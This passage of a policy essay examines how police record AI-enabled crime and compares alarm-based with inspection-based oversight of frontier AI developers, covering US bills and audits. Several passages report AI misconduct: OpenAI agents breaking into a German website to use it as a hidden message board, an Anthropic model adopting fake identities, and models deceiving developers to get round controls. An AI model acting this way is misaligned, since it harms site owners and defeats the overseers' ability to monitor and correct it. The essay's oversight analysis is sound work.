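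Face-to-face deliberation can include people without internet access or much schooling. In 2014 researchers held two deliberative polls in rural Uganda about local problems such as resettlement and population growth. Fishkin, Mayega and colleagues report in *Applying Deliberative Democracy in Africa* (2017) that the participants were representative, changed their opinions substantially and gave clear reasons, although many had little education. Frontier AI is further from daily life than these local problems, so deliberation about it might not produce the same results. Organisers could start with consequences people would recognise, such as an attack on a mobile-money service, and ask who should be responsible for preventing it.

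## How police learn of AI-enabled crime and how ready they are

A person who finds a mobile-money account empty knows that someone has taken the money, but may be unable to tell whether the thief used AI. This is often true of AI-enabled crime, meaning any offence in which the offender used AI. Police can investigate the theft without knowing about the AI, but unless a victim or an investigator notices it, they can't warn the public about a new method or tell ministers how much crime AI makes possible. The fourth premise is that oversight depends partly on institutions that recognise harm, and their ability to recognise it depends partly on how crimes get into the records.

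### From a harm to an official figure

The use of AI in a crime normally reaches the official figures in five steps. The victim realises that the offender used AI, then reports the offence and mentions the AI. The reporting service tags the report as AI-related. An officer investigates and may confirm or remove the tag. Finally, analysts add up the tagged cases and send the total to ministers.

Someone who reports a theft but misses the AI still appears in the theft figures, and only the AI goes unrecorded. The number of AI cases on record is

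recorded cases = true cases × *a* × *b* × *c* × *d*,

where *a* is the share of victims who recognise the AI, *b* is the share of those who report the offence and mention it, *c* is the share of such reports that the service tags, and *d* is the share of tagged cases in which the tag survives the investigation. If half the cases pass each of the first three steps, only an eighth remain. A count taken straight from victims' reports leaves out the investigation, so *d* is 1.

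### The British count

The City of London Police, the national lead force for fraud, counts reports in which victims name AI as a factor. It counted 193 in the 2024-25 financial year and 956 in 2025-26, and the reported losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. The force says the figures show that criminals are increasingly exploiting AI. They probably are, but reports could have risen just as much without any more crime if victims had become better at recognising AI. The table uses invented numbers to show three ways reports could rise from about 193 to about 956.

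| Scenario | True cases | Victim recognises AI | Victim reports it | Service tags it | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10,000 | 10% | 24% | 80% | 192 |
| Second year, only recognition changes | 10,000 | 50% | 24% | 80% | 960 |
| Second year, only the number of crimes changes | 50,000 | 10% | 24% | 80% | 960 |
| Second year, everything changes | 15,000 | 20% | 36% | 89% | 961 |

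When few victims recognise AI, small improvements in recognition have a large effect on the count. A rise from 1% to 5% in one year would multiply the count by five, just as a rise from 10% to 50% would, but hardly anyone would notice the smaller rise.

The National Assessment Centre's assessment for the government's 2026 Fraud Strategy found that criminals were increasingly using generative AI, so the actual number of cases has probably grown. Fraud reports in general have grown much more slowly than the AI reports. Investment fraud accounts for the largest share of the AI reports, and Police Professional's *Rising cost of investment fraud revealed* (2026) puts the 2025 rise in all investment-fraud reports at 31%, to 34,673. If the AI reports had grown at the same rate, they would have risen from 193 to about 253. The rest of the increase, a factor of nearly four, must come from fraudsters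 using AI in a larger share of cases, victims mentioning it more often, or changes in recording.

Report Fraud replaced an older reporting service, Action Fraud, in December 2025, two-thirds of the way through the second year. A presentation by Report Fraud (2026) describes it as a new service rather than a rebrand. If its form prompts people to mention AI, or its staff search reports more thoroughly, the count would rise even if victims knew no more than before. FStech's *Romance fraud victims lost over £102m last year* reports that police partly attribute a 29% increase in romance-fraud reports to growing awareness and confidence among victims.

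Losses grew faster than reports because the average loss rose from about £6,200 to £10,000. Fraudsters may have become better at using AI, or people with larger losses may have become more likely to mention AI when reporting the fraud. A few big cases could also explain the change, since five losses of £500,000 each would make up a quarter of the second year's total.

Either way, 956 is very small compared with the 4.1 million fraud incidents that Report Fraud gives for the year to December 2024. Nobody knows what share of those incidents involved AI, but 1% would be about 41,000 a year, 43 times the number in which victims named AI.

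Whether a victim recognizes that a crime involved AI can depend on other people. In one example from the police, a victim invested money after watching a video in which a celebrity seemed to recommend the investment, and later came across warnings that the video was probably made with AI. Without those warnings, the loss might have been recorded as ordinary investment fraud.

### The FBI's first count

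The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* contains the bureau's first count of complaints that mention AI. IC3, the Internet Crime Complaint Center, received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, of which 22,364, or 2.2%, had an AI tag. The tagged complaints accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses, or 4.3%. The FBI did not use the tag in earlier years, so these figures can't show whether AI-enabled crime is growing.

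The FBI applies the tag to any complaint that mentions AI. As written, that rule would cover a victim who wrongly guesses that a chatbot wrote a scammer's polished email, and perhaps one who mentions asking ChatGPT for advice afterwards. The formula for recorded cases therefore needs another term for false tags. If 1% of complaints about crimes that didn't involve AI mentioned it anyway, they would account for about 10,000 tags, nearly half the total.

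The count may also miss many cases. Complaints with an AI tag made up $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams, and the FBI takes the difference as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* goes further and suggests that most victims can't recognise it. The FBI's conclusion is plausible because a well-made fake is hard to spot, but neither conclusion follows from the two sums alone, since the share of losses that involved AI is unknown. If scammers used AI in cases worth 30% of the losses, victims recognised about a quarter of it by value, but if those cases were worth 8%, they recognised about nine-tenths.

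Victims seem least able to recognise AI in the crimes that most worry frontier developers. In ransomware attacks, criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment, as in the invented hospital case. Only 16 of the 3,611 ransomware complaints mentioned AI, and those 16 recorded no losses. A victim who sees a locked screen can't tell whether a person or a model found the way in, so the count would probably stay low even if AI became common in these attacks. Criminals may also have seldom used AI for ransomware in 2025, before Anthropic judged that its Mythos model could outdo most human experts at finding software flaws.

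The British and American counts also differ on how often fraudsters use AI. About 6% of the FBI's investment complaints mention it. In Britain, even if all 956 AI reports concerned investment fraud, they would be less than 3% of the investment-fraud reports received in 2025. American fraudsters may use AI more, but the FBI's broader definition is at least as likely an explanation. A politician who compared the two countries' totals could mistake differences in forms and clerical practice for a difference in how often fraudsters use AI.

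Older Americans have heard less about AI than younger ones, and they mention it less often in their complaints. People aged 60 and over mentioned AI in 1.6% of complaints, compared with 2.4% for everyone else, including those who gave no age. This gap is weak evidence that older victims are worse at recognising AI, because AI complaints made up 4.5% of older people's losses and 4.1% of other people's. Phishing, in which strangers send messages asking for personal details, also makes up a larger share of older people's complaints, and few phishing complaints mention AI.

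The FBI also cautions that it counts complaints rather than people, that some people file more than one, and that investigators may later reclassify a case. The crime types in its table of AI complaints add up to only about 13,500 of the total 22,364, so the figures for individual types may be too low.

### Sexual deepfakes and the decision to report

A person who sees a sexual deepfake of herself usually knows at once that it is fake, so recognition is much less of an obstacle to reporting. Police miss these cases mainly because victims decide not to tell them.

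*Examining public attitudes to deepfakes* (Desroches, Hull and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser commissioned the work from Crest Advisory, a crime and justice consultancy. Only 14% of respondents knew of the law on deepfakes at the time. The interviews took place in April 2025, two months before Parliament made it an offence to create sexually explicit deepfakes of people without their consent, so the 14% does not show how many people know the law today.

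Paul's *One in four Brits 'unconcerned' about AI deepfake porn images* also reports that 7% of the survey's respondents said someone had used their identity in a sexual or intimate deepfake, and that 51% of those had reported it to the police. The margin of error on the 51% is about nine points, since 7% of 1,700 is only about 120 people.

Together, the two percentages look too high. They imply that 3.6% of people aged 16 and over have reported such a deepfake to the police. England and Wales have roughly 50 million people of that age, so that would mean about 1.8 million reports, more than 50 times the number of investment-fraud reports in 2025. The survey question may have covered more than one year, but a longer period can hardly explain so large a number.

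Careless or mistaken answers may account for some of the 7%. In Alvarez and colleagues' survey, 1.8% of respondents claimed to know a fictional company, and an error that large would make up a quarter of the 7%. People who wrongly say they were victims may also wrongly say they told the police. In an Australian survey of 1,651 adults, a lower share, 3.7%, said that someone had made, posted or threatened to post deepfake pornography of them.

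The reasons victims gave for staying silent are probably more reliable than the percentages. Paul reports that the most common were embarrassment and doubt that the police would take the offence seriously. Other people's attitudes may add to that doubt. Desroches and colleagues found that 92% of respondents considered sexual deepfakes harmful, but most thought that other crimes, such as phone theft, did more harm. Telling victims more about AI would do little to reduce their embarrassment or doubt, but seeing a police officer act on such reports might do more.

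Some offences come to light without the victim reporting them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, counts reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Its count for the first ten months of the year rose from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025 (Jacques, 2025, *New research reveals concerning public attitudes towards non-consensual, sexual deepfakes*). This count depends much less on whether victims can recognise AI, though more searching or more reports from the public could still raise it.

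### Fear of AI-enabled crime

People can worry a lot about AI-enabled crime and still fail to notice it when it happens. In *Perceived risk of victimisation by artificial intelligence enabled crimes*, Voce, Voce and Morgan (2026) analysed answers that 6,292 Australian internet users gave in July and August 2024. About half worried about becoming victims of such a crime, and 19% thought it likely within the next 12 months.

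The researchers, at the Australian Institute of Criminology, think people probably overestimate the risk, as they do with more traditional crimes. They infer this, because the survey did not measure how many people had been victims of AI-enabled crime. The fears are not obviously excessive. Cyber Daily's *Nearly half of Australians experienced cyber crime in 2025* (2026) reports that 45% of respondents in the institute's next survey had experienced cybercrime in the past year. If offenders had used AI against two-fifths of those victims, the 19% would have been about right. The true share may be much lower, but nobody has measured it.

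Survey responses suggest that many people would misjudge when AI is involved in a crime. Respondents thought AI location tracking was the misuse most likely to affect them or someone they knew (46%). Voce and colleagues point out that AI's role in the harm is less obvious in location tracking than in other misuses, and that the answers may reflect a general concern about surveillance. A jealous partner, for example, can track someone's phone without AI. If victims misjudged AI's role in the same way when reporting crimes, they would wrongly attribute some crimes to AI and miss its use in others.

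People aged 50 and over were less likely than younger adults to think that many of the AI misuses were common in Australia, but more likely than those under 35 to expect that they or someone they knew would be a target. Depending on the misuse, between 18% and 32% of respondents gave no view on whether it was common.

A warning does not make a good deepfake easy to spot. In an experiment by Lewis and colleagues (2023), more than 1,000 people in Britain were told that one of five videos was a deepfake and asked to identify it. Only 21.6% chose correctly, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Familiarity with deepfakes did not help much. A victim who sees a single video with no warning has a harder task, but may do better with other clues, such as a relative who says she never made the call.

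Worry doesn't reliably lead to reports either. Most cybercrime in Australia goes unreported, according to Cyber Daily. Anthony Morgan, one of the researchers, told The Nightly (*Nearly half of Australians fell victim to a cybercrime in 2024*) that community surveys give a different picture from reported data. Surveys can capture crimes that victims didn't report, but they still depend on victims noticing that AI was used.

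### How ready the police are

Police can recognize some AI-enabled crimes that victims do not. If a man reports that his daughter phoned to ask for money but later denied calling, an officer who knows about voice cloning can record that the voice may have been cloned, even if the man has never heard of the technology.

*AI and Serious Online Crime* (2025) is the best-known British study of how well police are prepared for AI-enabled crime. CETaS, the security research centre of the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI), produced it with Lancaster University. It draws on four months of consultation and interviews with people in government, industry and law enforcement in Britain and Europe. The study found that criminals' use of AI was still at an early stage but accelerating substantially, especially in financial crime, child sexual abuse material, phishing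 and romance scams. Its main conclusion, as summarised in Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*, is that police lack the tools to deal with such crime effectively.

Interviews of this kind can show where investigations fail, but not how often. People who work on AI-enabled crime also have reasons to think it deserves more money, although they are the most likely to know what is missing.

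The report proposed an AI Crime Taskforce within the National Crime Agency, which deals with serious and organised crime. The taskforce would collect data from all British police forces on how criminal groups use AI, which would fix the third step of the chain, where reports are tagged. It would also use AI to disrupt criminal networks. The agency promised to "closely examine" the recommendations, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency responds to AI crime warning*.

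*Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (MacDermott, 2026) surveyed 59 people who examine digital evidence, most of them in Britain. Of these, 71% said their employer had issued no guidance or legislation on deepfakes, 14% said it had, and the rest were unsure. Only 22% felt confident that they could detect a deepfake, while 36% did not and 42% were unsure.

These percentages are weak evidence about police officers. Only 13 respondents worked in law enforcement or government agencies, and the largest group, 17 people, were academics. The 42 respondents who had no guidance could all be among the 46 who worked elsewhere, so every police officer in the survey may have received some. Respondents also chose to take part after seeing the survey advertised at conferences or online, or after getting the link from a colleague. MacDermott has published the data, so other researchers could analyse the 13 separately, but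 that group is too small to show much about 43 police forces.

The date of the survey is uncertain. The paper dates it to March to October 2024 but describes recruiting at events held in 2025. The correct year is probably 2025, since the survey's ethics approval number begins with 25. The year matters because deepfakes and the tools for detecting them change quickly.

Of the 49 respondents who answered a question about casework, 28 had never handled a case that required them to analyse a deepfake. Such cases may be rare, or units may be missing them because they do not check for deepfakes. Respondents mostly had a poor opinion of the available AI detection tools. Of the 51 who answered a question about them, 14 called the tools ineffective and 9 called them reasonably effective. Several feared that a tool would flag genuine material or pass a fake. A wrong result can do serious damage in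 a criminal case, so an officer may be right to distrust a tool that works most of the time.

### Training and PoliceAI

The College of Policing, which sets standards and trains officers in England and Wales, created its first course on deepfakes in May 2024 (Boyle, 2024, *College creates first-ever training course on 'emergent' deepfakes threat*). The course covers what a deepfake is, how criminals use them, and how to spot one, respond and support victims (College of Policing, *New training available on deepfake content*). Every force can use it online.

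The announcement doesn't state how many officers are expected to take the course, and its availability doesn't show that many have taken it. It also acknowledges that it is often impossible to tell genuine content from fake, so the lessons on responding and supporting victims may be more useful than the one on spotting fakes. An officer who can't tell whether a video is fake can still save the original file, ask where it came from and send it to a specialist.

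The government's larger effort is PoliceAI, a national centre launched on 10 June 2026. The government's announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, puts its funding at £75 million over three years. *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* (2026), from the National Police Chiefs' Council, says the centre has around 50 employees, little more than one for each of the 43 forces it serves in England and Wales.

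Most of PoliceAI's early work is about using AI rather than recognising crimes committed with it. In its first year, it plans to have up to ten forces test AI tools that sort and summarise evidence, before offering them to all forces in 2027. Other projects analyse security-camera footage and help return stolen tools to their owners. Ministers forecast at launch that the centre would free up police time equivalent to 3,000 extra officers. If it does, forces will have more time for all their work, including investigating AI-enabled crime.

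The Policing AI Threat Hub deals with criminal use of AI. A government factsheet, *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), says the hub will improve training and guidance, protect the courts from false evidence made with AI, and bring "better recording of AI-enabled crime". The hub will also try to supply forces with deepfake detectors tested against a common standard. These plans address several of the weaknesses that CETaS and MacDermott describe. They also show that in June 2026, more than a year after CETaS proposed collecting national data, the government still thought recording needed to improve.

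Little is public about what the hub has done since its launch. The launch announcements gave it no separate budget and set no target, such as the share of fraud reports that staff should check for AI. Outside scrutiny has focused on another promise, a public register of the AI tools that police use, which matters for oversight of the police but will not help anyone count AI-enabled crimes. The first version is due in autumn 2026. In August, *England and Wales growing gap between power and regulation of police AI*, from the civil liberties monitoring group Statewatch, warned that the register might be incomplete and voluntary.

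Officers who use AI also need to understand its limits. Liberty, a civil liberties group that campaigns against some police uses of AI, describes a ban in the West Midlands that relied on false information about violence at a match in Amsterdam. Microsoft's Copilot had made the information up, and officers had not checked it properly. Regular chatbot use might not have prevented the mistake, since regular users in the survey that Mishra reanalysed knew no more about hallucination than people who never used chatbots.

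### Police in other countries

British police who recognise an AI-enabled fraud may be unable to arrest the offender, who may be abroad. Report Fraud says that 70% of fraud has an international element, and the FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment scams to organised groups in Southeast Asia. CETaS therefore recommended a working group on AI-enabled crime within Europol, the EU's police agency. The group could also agree on what counts as AI-enabled, so that countries' totals are comparable.

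International bodies have published more about the threat than about police readiness. MacDermott cites a 2024 report by Interpol, the international police organisation, on how criminals use synthetic media and the difficulties this causes investigators. The paper also cites a 2023 report by the US Department of Homeland Security, which concluded that no single measure would be enough and that countries need better technology, education and regulation together. Neither report tests whether officers recognise AI when a victim describes a crime. The FBI's count also records only what the public wrote, so it provides little evidence of how skilled the agents who read it are.

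Evidence from poorer countries is scarcer still. The recognition chain suggests that official counts there would miss more AI-enabled crime. If the half of Kenyans who had heard nothing about AI in 2025 could not name it in a report, at most about half of victims there could pass its first step. Training the officers who take reports would probably improve the records sooner than teaching the public about AI, because there are far fewer officers and they hear about many cases. But it would not help victims who live far from a police station or expect nothing from the police.

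### What lawmakers and judges know

Researchers have quizzed the public about AI but seem not to have tested legislators or judges in a comparable way. The available evidence shows only how they can learn about it. During a debate on a policing bill in January 2026, for example, a minister in the House of Lords promised to send a fellow member examples of how police use AI. The letter, Katz (2026), in *Crime and Policing Bill*, followed about two weeks later. Members of a parliament can obtain information that ordinary citizens can't, but they have to know enough to ask, and a letter like this one gives them the government's own account.

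Judges have a different problem because they depend on the evidence that the two sides bring. They may accept a fake recording as genuine, or reject a genuine one because a defendant says AI made it. Hearing more about deepfakes might reduce the first mistake and increase the second. Some of MacDermott's respondents worried that the mere existence of deepfakes could undermine jurors' confidence in real evidence. A 2026 Northumbria University study of AI in criminal justice made 26 recommendations to the judiciary, police, prosecutors and other bodies, including better training for the workforce. This suggests that the researchers found existing training inadequate, but it isn't a measurement of what the workforce lacks.

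British ministers acted before they had good statistics. They announced PoliceAI in January 2026, when the latest full-year count of fraud reports that named AI was 193. The City of London Police published the figure of 956 only in the second half of the year. By June the government had also made it illegal to create or supply tools that generate intimate images of people without their consent. Ministers can learn of a problem from intelligence assessments, campaigners and news stories as well as through the reporting chain. They can therefore take up an issue despite a low count, at least when the harm is as easy to picture as a sexual deepfake.

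### Awareness, or staff, tools and law

In Britain, a general lack of awareness of AI can't be the main reason so few reports mention it. DSIT found in 2026 that 97% of adults were aware of AI, yet victims named it in only 956 reports. To name AI, victims must know it exists and also notice some sign of it in the crime. More specific knowledge might help. Someone who has heard of cloned voices can hang up and ring a relative back, which may prevent the fraud altogether and matters more than recording it accurately.

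Problems other than low awareness of AI are mostly what hold back the later stages, from reporting to investigation. Victims of sexual deepfakes need to believe that the police will act. The reporting service needs to add a clear question about AI to its form, which should cost little. Forensic units need reliable tools and guidance on using them, and fraud investigators need time and cooperation from abroad. The law seems to be less of a problem in Britain than it was, since Parliament has created several offences aimed at AI, and fraud is a crime whatever method the offender uses.

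Police awareness matters when AI can be used to fake evidence. If a recording seems to show a woman threatening her former husband, an officer who doesn't consider that it might be fake could arrest her when she is the victim. Extra staff wouldn't correct that mistake unless one of them questioned the recording. Fraud counts can't measure the whole problem either, because nobody would report a case like this as an AI-enabled crime.

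Police could find out which step loses the most cases by having specialists examine a random sample of 1,000 fraud reports for signs of AI. If they found it in 100, about 10% of all reported frauds would involve AI, give or take two points. They could then check how many of the 100 victims had mentioned AI and how many of those reports had been tagged. If only 10 victims had mentioned it, recognition would be the main problem. If 80 had mentioned it but the service had tagged only 10, the remedy would be a better form or better-trained staff. Repeating this each year would show whether a rise like the one from 193 to 956 came from more crime or from better recognition.

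The sample would miss unreported crimes, and specialists could not always tell whether AI was used, especially if the victim had deleted the messages. Sampling would work worst for an attack in which a model found the software flaw but left no trace on the victim's computer. The best evidence of AI use in such a case may be in the records of the company that runs the model, which overseers would never check if they waited for complaints.

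## Forms of oversight that need less public awareness

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes "fire-alarm" oversight from "police-patrol" oversight. In fire-alarm oversight, a legislature lets citizens and interest groups challenge what an agency does, and steps in when they object. In police-patrol oversight, the legislature inspects a sample of the agency's work on its own initiative.

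The two political scientists asked why the US Congress seemed to neglect supervising federal agencies. They argued that Congress did supervise them, mostly through alarms, because alarms suited its members. People with a grievance look for the problems at their own expense, and members get credit for solving a constituent's problem but not for spending a month inspecting an office where nothing is wrong.

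The same distinction applies to overseeing AI companies, but "alarm-based" and "inspection-based" are clearer names, since real police depend mostly on alarms. The fourth premise, that oversight depends on the public's views and on institutions that recognise harm, is much more convincing for alarm-based oversight than for the inspection-based kind.

### Which parts of AI governance depend on alarms

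| Arrangement | Who starts it | What victims must know |
|---|---|---|
| Police report or lawsuit | The victim | That AI was involved and, for a lawsuit against a developer, whose it was |
| Leak or news story | An employee or journalist | Nothing |
| Incident report required by law | The developer | Nothing |
| Testing by a government institute | The government | Nothing |
| Audit of a developer's safety claims | An outside reviewer | Nothing |

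Police reports, lawsuits and leaks are alarms, while testing and audits are inspections. A mandatory incident report is a mixture of the two, because the developer is required to raise the alarm about itself.

Alarms can work even if very few victims are well informed. If each of *n* victims has a chance *r* of recognising that AI was involved and telling someone who can act, the chance of at least one alarm is

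1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

With *r* at 1%, 500 victims will raise an alarm 99% of the time, but ten victims only about 10% of the time. Deepfake investment adverts reach thousands of people, so ministers hear about them even though the official counts probably miss most cases. An attack on a few hospitals would probably not raise an alarm, because it has so few victims. If the model leaves no trace that a victim could see, *r* is zero and no number of victims will raise an alarm. Even a successful alarm comes after the harm, which is a serious drawback if the first incident could be a catastrophe.

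An alarm can take months to reach the public. In May 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked into a German website and used it as a message board for each other, but the public learned of it only on 4 September, when Reuters reported it. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) relays Reuters' finding that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and "kept it under wraps". Since they had known for weeks rather than months, a duty to report incidents might have brought the news forward only to some point in the summer. For the company to notice and report the incident sooner, it would have needed to monitor the agents better.

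### Inspection in late 2026

Governments test some frontier models before release. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, does this testing. In May 2026 it announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) calls this a striking turn for an administration that had promised light-touch regulation. Executive Order 14409 has since added a classified government assessment while keeping the general approach voluntary, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute publishes more of its findings. One of its reports described an Anthropic model taking on several fake identities, which gave journalists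 a specific finding to report.

Outside reviewers also examine developers' safety claims, but the developers mostly set the terms. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in favour of licensed private inspectors, says that the strongest independent work comes from small groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which rely on whatever access they can negotiate. A reviewer who needs the company's permission to return has an incentive to soften criticism.

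The White House wants such reviews to become routine. In October it unveiled a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). The force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The deadline alone doesn't determine what the auditors may see or whether they can publish it.

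Some incident reports are already mandatory. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act sets a limit of 72 hours. The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with an early federal draft, the Great American AI Act. The draft was broader in that it did not require actual harm for an incident to count, but it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The public could not report such deception, because it happens inside the company.

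### The three bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three substantial bills on frontier AI, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table is based on the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Bill | Who examines the models | Main control |
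|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Evaluations and a power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards set by the government, and a power to block release |

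The FRONTIER Act has the longest public history. Representative Lori Trahan led the original with the Republican Jay Obernolte and has since revised it without his formal support. The July version shows in detail how a law can make inspection routine. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes three tiers of developer. The lowest tier covers anyone who has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and tell the regulator about critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer.

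Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly audit. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must retain a licensed verification organisation, which can demand unredacted records at any time. If the organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use, and the power over internal use matters for systems that the public never sees.

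Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further by requiring a licence for each release, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the draft would include civil penalties and emergency powers, and states could adopt stronger protections. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months, which is long enough for a frontier model to become ordinary.

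None of these inspections would require the public to know anything about frontier AI, because an evaluator inside a laboratory can find a dangerous capability directly. However, a major provision of the SAFE AI Act does rely on outsiders to raise the alarm. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, but someone has to bring the claim. The owner of a hacked website, for example, would have to discover that AI agents had broken in and whose agents they were. Incident reports could supply that information if the regulator passed it on.

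Inspection also has weaknesses. OpenAI has proposed a federal law under which CAISI would test models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, commented that mandatory testing is only as strong as the agency's capacity, so CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Inspectors can also look for the wrong thing. The Washington Examiner article argues that nobody can yet say when a model has had enough testing to count as safe. A victim's complaint may therefore reveal an unexpected harm that no test covered, so inspection can't fully replace alarms.

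### The risk that inspectors serve the industry

Inspection doesn't depend on victims noticing harm, but the people who supervise the inspectors still need to understand their work. If voters can't follow what the inspectors do, they can't easily tell whether the inspectors are working for them. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Downs's reasoning about producers and consumers helps explain why. Independent inspectors may also be hard to find for frontier AI, because many of the people able to test a leading model have worked for a developer or may want to.

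Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, which the company circulated confidentially in Congress until Politico obtained it in October 2026, is a good test of this worry. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as payment was "not contingent on the evaluations' results". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was. Anthropic described the proposals as sensible policies that it had advocated openly since June.

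Banning payment by results may not be enough to keep an evaluator honest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, examines a similar arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors. These auditors often reported pollution just under the legal limit when it was really above it. In an experiment with 473 factories, the researchers randomly assigned some to a new system in which each factory got a randomly chosen auditor, a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

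The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of the money mattered. Checking a pollution reading is also much easier than checking a judgement that a model is safe. Still, the experiment suggests that a regulator should assign auditors and check their work. The July FRONTIER text did less than that, because the largest developers would hire their own verification organisations. The government would license these organisations, and Congress's audit office would report every year on whether they were independent of the industry.

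Experts can lose legitimacy even if industry hasn't captured them. Most people accept the work of aviation inspectors without understanding it, partly because they can see how often planes crash. When two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Congress investigated and found that the regulator had left too much of the safety work to Boeing employees. Nobody can judge AI inspectors this way if their main job is to prevent a disaster that has never happened. Ten years without a disaster could mean that the inspectors did excellent work or that there was little danger. If they blocked a popular product, many people might conclude that they had invented the risk.

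### Whether politicians will pay for inspection

McCubbins and Schwartz's argument implies that elected politicians will neglect inspection unless voters reward it. Every legislator benefits from a good inspectorate no matter who supervises it, so each also has a reason to leave the supervision to colleagues. Only about 1% of American voters named AI as their main concern in 2026, so on this account we would expect Congress to have done almost nothing about frontier models.

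Politicians have acted before most voters asked them to. In 2023, when few people could have named a frontier risk, Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how US policy debate shifted after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, most noticeably among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing such risks. The announcement seems to have moved officials more than years of rising public awareness had, though general public unease may have made the change easier.

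Starting an inspectorate is probably easier than keeping one. The Office of Technology Assessment, the US Congress's own expert body on technology, cost about $20 million a year. Congress closed it in 1995 to save money, and too few voters knew of it for the closure to cause a political backlash. A testing institute could disappear the same way during a budget dispute. Public awareness may therefore matter more for protecting inspections than for creating them, since companies will probably still follow the issue after most people have lost interest.

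### What informed intermediaries can do

The usual reply to these objections is that journalists, unions, consumer groups and opposition politicians can watch the inspectors on the public's behalf and explain what they find in terms that people can use. Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft bill after Politico published it on 16 October, and within four days the company said it would revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Hardly any voters needed to hear about the draft for this to happen. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Trahan likewise credits criticism from Public Knowledge, a consumer-rights group, with improving the FRONTIER Act.

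Intermediaries can also speak for people who know little about the technology. In 2023 the American screenwriters' union won contract terms that limit studios' use of AI, and members could support those terms without knowing how a model works. In September 2026 organisations including Consumer Reports and Common Cause wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they complained that AI companies tell voters and Congress little about what their models can do.

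The weakness of the reply, as that complaint suggests, is that intermediaries can pass on only what they can find out. Politico needed a leak, and employees who speak up may be punished for it. Hashim and Irwin report that OpenAI fired three staff members in October, one of whom believed it was for putting safety first. Intermediaries also have their own interests. A group that raises money by warning about AI may exaggerate, and a union cares more about its members' jobs than about anyone else's.

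*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) examines when legislators can learn from people who know more than they do. An informant is easier to believe if she wants the same outcome as her listener, has given something up to speak, or would be penalized for lying. Even a legislator who understands nothing about model testing can use these signs. For example, if an auditor whose income comes from AI companies declares a model dangerous, her warning deserves attention because it puts her income at risk. The legislator learns much less if she declares the model safe.

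Publishing inspectors' findings makes it easier for outsiders to check their work. The July FRONTIER text would have required developers to publish their audit reports with sensitive parts removed. But PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026) notes that the text also exempted the assessment reports sent to the regulator from freedom-of-information requests. Some secrecy is justified, since a full account of how a model finds software flaws would help criminals. A regulator could still publish what it tested, whether the model passed and what the developer had to change. Few people would read this, but a handful of competent critics would be enough to expose a careless inspection.

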